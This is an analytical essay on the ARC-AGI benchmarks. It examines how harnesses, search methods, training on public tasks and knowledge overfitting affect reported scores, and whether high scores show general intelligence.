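The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the gap at maximum effort is almost as wide. The score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's account of a model that has to work out the game again at every turn. But preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still adds more than 60 points, so how the adapter handles the game's history must also matter.

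ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which may be true. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, but it is different from working out how an unfamiliar game works, and a score of 62.7% depends on both.

The paired scores also make it easy to compare the wrong numbers. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. However, the article's headline overstates the harness's role. Memory settings similar to the adapter's had raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, though on the public games, so Astra's result needed a better model as well as better software. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with the adapter, but it scores about 30 points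 lower without it.

### Memory or strategy

Other harnesses do much more than preserve memory. *Schema* (2026) has the model write a program that reproduces the rules of the game, check it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. This harness scored 34 to 41 points higher than ordinary coding harnesses, in which the same models could already keep notes and run code. When the researchers replaced the program with a prose description, the score fell from 72.9% to 58.8%. On one game level, the prose version needed 1,219 actions, while the full system needed 279.

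*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that follows a similar plan. With GPT-5.5, the agent completely solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%, although the model had scored only 0.4% in ARC Prize's official test. The harness contained no information about particular games, so it was not tailored in the way that failed in the Duke test.

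These systems still give the language model a method for solving the games, which the memory settings do not. ARC-AGI-3's designers list modelling a game and planning within it among the abilities they want to measure. In *Schema*, people decided in advance that the solver should build an explicit model of the game, test it and plan with it. The language model still has to discover each game's rules, but it no longer has to come up with that method, so *Schema*'s score measures the language model and the harness together.

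The boundary is not always clear. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes designs ranging from a light loop in which the model can run Python to systems that divide exploring, modelling and planning among specialised agents. In one such test, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, and it wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat, and then wrote a program to predict the movements of patrols. The model devised these tools itself, which is closer to what the test is meant to measure. But the human players had no computer to write programs on, so even this result is not directly comparable with theirs.

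## Whether high scores show general intelligence or preparation for the test

A score can also rise because developers trained a system on similar puzzles, or found a method that works on ARC and little else. ARC Prize's organisers acknowledged in 2024 that this could happen with the first version.

### The flaws of ARC-AGI-1

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) lists several flaws in the private tasks, which decide the competition. Every competition since 2020 had used the same 100 tasks. With so few, scores depend partly on which puzzles are chosen. A solver able to do half of all such puzzles would score between 40% and 60% on about 95% of sets that size. Teams had also received about 10,000 scores on these tasks. Scores don't reveal the answers, but if a team adds a routine for mirrored patterns and gains a point, it learns that the hidden set probably includes one.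 Over thousands of submissions, teams can fit their solvers to those 100 puzzles. The public evaluation tasks also seemed easier than the private ones, so a score on one set was a poor guide to the other.

Brute-force program search could also solve many tasks. A programmer writes a library of grid operations, such as rotate, crop, recolour and drop, and the computer tries combinations of them until one reproduces all the example outputs. With 100 operations there are 10 billion five-step programs but only 10,000 two-step ones, which a computer can try quickly. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two steps.

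The best entry of 2020 solved 20% of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49%, all using some form of this search. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large part of the set gave no useful signal about AGI. The 49% combines the results of many programs, though a single search program later reached 40%.

### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, built a system that showed GPT-4o the example grids and had it write thousands of Python programs for each task. The system ran every program on the examples, had GPT-4o debug the most promising failures, and took its answers from the programs that fitted best. It solved 43% of the semi-private tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-4o when asked for the answer directly.

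Chollet could take Greenblatt's result as support for his view, because he had suggested in 2019 that a learned model should guide a search through programs. On his account, GPT-4o supplied the building blocks and the search recombined them. Critics who thought that low scores understated language models could also cite the result. GPT-4o had written correct programs for puzzles whose solutions it had presumably never seen, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only retrieves stored answers. The experiment can't separate the model's contribution from the search's, and Greenblatt's work on the prompts also contributed.

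Chollet and colleagues also argued that a score means little unless readers know how much computing produced it, because a search does better the longer it runs. They estimated that Greenblatt's method would reach 85%, twice his score, with about 100 million programs per task, at least 10,000 times as many as he used.

### o3 and its training

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 at two settings that OpenAI had chosen:

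| Setting | Attempts sampled per task | Tokens per semi-private task | Semi-private score | Public evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | about 335,000 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| High compute | 1,024 | about 57 million | 87.5% | 91.5% |

On the semi-private tasks, each attempt was about 56,000 tokens long at either setting, so the extra computing power went into more attempts. Halving the number of failures took about 170 times as much computing. Estimates of the cost at the high setting range from $3,460 to $20,000 per task because OpenAI had not yet set a price. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

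OpenAI said it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this made ARC-AGI a test of rules learned in training instead of reasoning from scratch. Its author suspected that the training explained most of the score, reasoning that OpenAI would otherwise have published a result for o3 without that training.

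Other users replied that the public training set is meant for training, that OpenAI had not used all of it, and that earlier champions had trained on ARC far more intensively. They added that people, too, practise before they do a job well. The author apologised for the word "cheating" but maintained that it is misleading to chart systems trained for the test on the same scale as systems that were not.

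OpenAI broke no rule by training o3 on 300 public tasks, and those tasks can't contain the answers to the hidden ones. But some unknown part of the rise from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7%, which ARC-AGI's defenders cite, is due to practice. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at medium effort, but OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model, so its score doesn't show how much of the rise came from practice.

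### Can search pass the test without intelligence?

Pfister and Jud, whose institute Lab42 ran the ARC competitions of 2022 and 2023, hold that even an honest pass would show little. Their argument in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* runs as follows:

1. A small, finite set of operations can express all the core knowledge that the tasks draw on.
2. Every task therefore has the same structure: the solver must select some of these operations and combine them into a rule.
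3. The solver can check any candidate rule on the example pairs before answering, as often as its computing power allows.
4. So a system can succeed by trying huge numbers of combinations. It never has to work out how to represent the problem, which is often the harder part.
5. Most problems outside the test come with no fixed set of operations and allow few trials. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink.

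They conclude that o3's score came from knowledge and computing power and not from intelligence.

The search programs of 2020 fit this description well, and Greenblatt's system fits much of it. The fourth step is the weak point, because the number of combinations grows so fast that blind trial works only on short rules. A rule can also fit every example and still be wrong, like the unintended rules that Beger and colleagues found, so a solver needs some sense of which rules are plausible. Trying out rules is compatible with intelligence, since people also test their guesses against the examples, though they need only a few.

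It is uncertain how many candidate solutions o3 needed. Pfister and Jud rely on Chollet's speculation that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning. If he was right, o3's candidates were instructions in ordinary language, so it could not check them exactly by running them as programs. It also solved three-quarters of the tasks with six attempts each, which is too few to call mass trial, although one attempt of 56,000 tokens can contain many discarded ideas.

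ARC Prize replied that nobody could have got such results from GPT-4 by adding computing power. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate, published the same month, that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% with GPT-4o and enough money. A better defence is that cost matters. Chollet's 2019 formula has no term for computing power, but after o3 ARC Prize made cost a required part of every reported score.

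Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues more generally that inferring general intelligence from a pass commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because a system might pass by other methods. He imagines a company that generates every possible grid pattern and pays people to label the transformations, so that the model only has to look up what those people worked out.

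Taken literally, this scheme is impossible, because even a 3 by 3 grid can have a billion colourings. The realistic version is to train on a large sample of artificial tasks, as competitors do. One public collection has 400,000 of them.

Roitblat is right that a pass proves nothing by itself, but it can still be evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if general) ÷ P(pass if narrow)

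A pass is strong evidence of general intelligence only if narrow systems rarely pass, so the objection depends on how well they do. If half of them passed, a pass could at most double the odds that a system is generally intelligent. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 7 million parameters, tiny compared with any modern language model, that solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Another system, CompressARC, starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Nobody would call either generally intelligent. But Chollet's formula rewards learning from little experience, and CompressARC learns from almost none, so its success is not an obvious case of cheating the measure.

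### The redesign

Chollet and Knoop's team announced in late 2024 that ARC-AGI-2 would have larger hidden sets, separate ones for feedback and for final scoring, and more even difficulty. Chollet forecast that o3 might score below 30% on it even with high compute, while a smart person would exceed 95% without training. The finished version dealt with the old flaws like this:

| Flaw in ARC-AGI-1 | Change in ARC-AGI-2 |
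|---|---|
| The same 100 private tasks in every competition | 120 private and 120 semi-private tasks |
| Thousands of scores on the private tasks | Teams see only semi-private scores until the competition closes |
| Easy to search by brute force | Longer rules, and no two tasks that one program would solve |
| Sets of uneven difficulty | Average human success within one percentage point across the evaluation sets |
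| Scores that depend on spending | Cost per task published beside the score |

The larger private set barely reduces the role of chance. The standard error of a 50% score falls from 5 points to 4.6.

The main change is in the rules. Chollet and colleagues describe a task in which the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver must place them in order. Some rules depend on context, such as one in which the colour of a shape's outline determines the side on which to stack it. Other tasks define their own symbols, such as a rectangle whose number of holes indicates which shapes should take its colour.

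These changes lowered the scores of the solvers of the time. On the semi-private sets, the 2020 winner dropped from 17% on ARC-AGI-1 to 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, the 2024 winner from 56% to 2.5%, and the released o3 from 53% to 3%. Chollet and colleagues treat any score under 5% as noise.

The drop in scores on ARC-AGI-2 does not prove that the earlier scores reflected no general ability. If a system gets a single rule right 53% of the time, and its successes are independent, it will solve only 0.53⁵, or about 4%, of tasks that combine five such rules. ARC-AGI-2 also has larger grids, which lower models' scores for reasons that may have little to do with reasoning. Still, people's average scores did not fall as sharply, so people must combine rules much more reliably than these systems did.

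The redesign made the tasks harder to solve by search, but not impossible. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest rule describing the examples, using pattern detectors to decide what to try. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. That score is well above noise and about what the third-placed team of 2025 scored on the private set.

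### From 3% to saturation

AI systems reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2 less than a year after its release. The 2025 scores come from Chollet and colleagues and from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The March 2026 score comes from the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Faisal reports the competition result that ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026.

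| Date | System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | Commercial model | 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC | Competition winner, offline | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Commercial model with added software | 54% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's harness | Commercial model with added software | 75% (public tasks) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Commercial model | 83.3% |
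| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Commercial model | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model | Competition winner, offline | 91.25% |

Some of the rise came from software that makes a model propose a solution, check it and revise it. The start-up Poetiq's version raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Such software benefits from the feature that Pfister and Jud criticise, because the example pairs let a solver test its work without penalty.

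The competition entries are better evidence about narrow methods. NVARC won in 2025 by training on large amounts of artificial puzzle data and then retraining on each test puzzle, at $0.20 per task. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that existing methods could reach 85% accuracy with engineering alone, but that reaching it efficiently would require new scientific ideas. By December four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks, and Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* describes the contest as having strict efficiency limits, so either researchers found the new ideas within a year or engineering achieved more than expected.

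These results make a pass on ARC-AGI-2 weaker evidence of general intelligence than it was in 2025. Teams built systems to win this competition, and four succeeded, so the chance that a narrow system passes is no longer small.

### What hidden tasks protect against

Private tasks exclude memorised answers, and Chen's system was tested offline on hidden tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Semi-private tasks give less protection, because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers.

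Developers can prepare a model for the type of task even when the test puzzles are secret. Chollet and colleagues call the result knowledge overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so a hidden test set exposes the problem. A reasoning model, however, can adapt what it learned in training to somewhat different tasks. If it has trained on enough public ARC puzzles and the hidden ones resemble them, it can solve the hidden ones without being able to handle really unfamiliar tasks. Chollet and colleagues assert that this was happening on both grid versions, by accident or by design.

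ARC Prize's software sent grids of digits to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's designers assign to those digits. Its training data must have included ARC material, and the model must have recognised the format.

This is convincing evidence of exposure but doesn't show how much the exposure helped. The colour code appears in public software and discussions of the test, so a model could learn it without practising any puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect. GPT-5.2's scores dropped when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with other symbols, which suggests that familiarity adds several points or more.

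ARC Prize's usual check for overfitting would not detect knowledge of the puzzle type, because that knowledge raises public and semi-private scores together. In 2024 ARC Prize treated a result as overfitted if the two scores differed by more than ten points. This catches a system that has memorised public answers, and o3 passed the check at both settings. The redesign may have made the problem worse. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the public and hidden sets to make scores comparable, and the more alike the sets are, the better practice on one prepares a solver for the other.

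### Two readings of the high scores

On the optimistic reading, ARC scores have risen because models have become better at handling new problems in general. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was not proof of AGI. With the memory features that OpenAI designed for it, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Large-scale trial and error within the game can't explain this result, because every wasted action lowers the score.

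Faisal reports that the organisers also connect the skills needed for ARC-AGI-3 with AI's recent successes in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. These successes are good evidence that current models can do far more than grid puzzles. It is less clear that they show the ability to learn anything a person can. Chollet and colleagues had already said that a field is ripe for automation when the training data contains the relevant knowledge and answers can be checked reliably. Mathematics meets both conditions, since it has a vast literature and proofs that can be checked.

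The Decoder's headline gives the other explanation, that high ARC scores came from "relentless AI optimization". Four leading companies published ARC scores when they launched models in 2025, so they had a reason to improve them. A new version gives the best chance to tell the two explanations apart, because existing models are tested on it before anyone can prepare. First scores on new versions have been poor. The released o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In March 2026, models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-5.4 Pro reached 83.3% on the earlier grid puzzles. The low ARC-AGI-3 scores were partly due to ARC Prize's plain harness. Even so, skill at one version transferred poorly to the next, as one would expect if much of it was specific to the format. Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 six months after the public games appeared. That was long enough for OpenAI to have trained it on similar games,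 and ARC Prize's analysis does not settle whether OpenAI did.

ARC-AGI-4 may allow another such comparison. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require models to invent new ideas, not just apply known ones. If models that predate the test do well on it immediately under fair memory settings, preparation for a known format will be a much less plausible explanation. A low score will be harder to interpret unless ARC Prize also shows that ordinary people can do the tasks.
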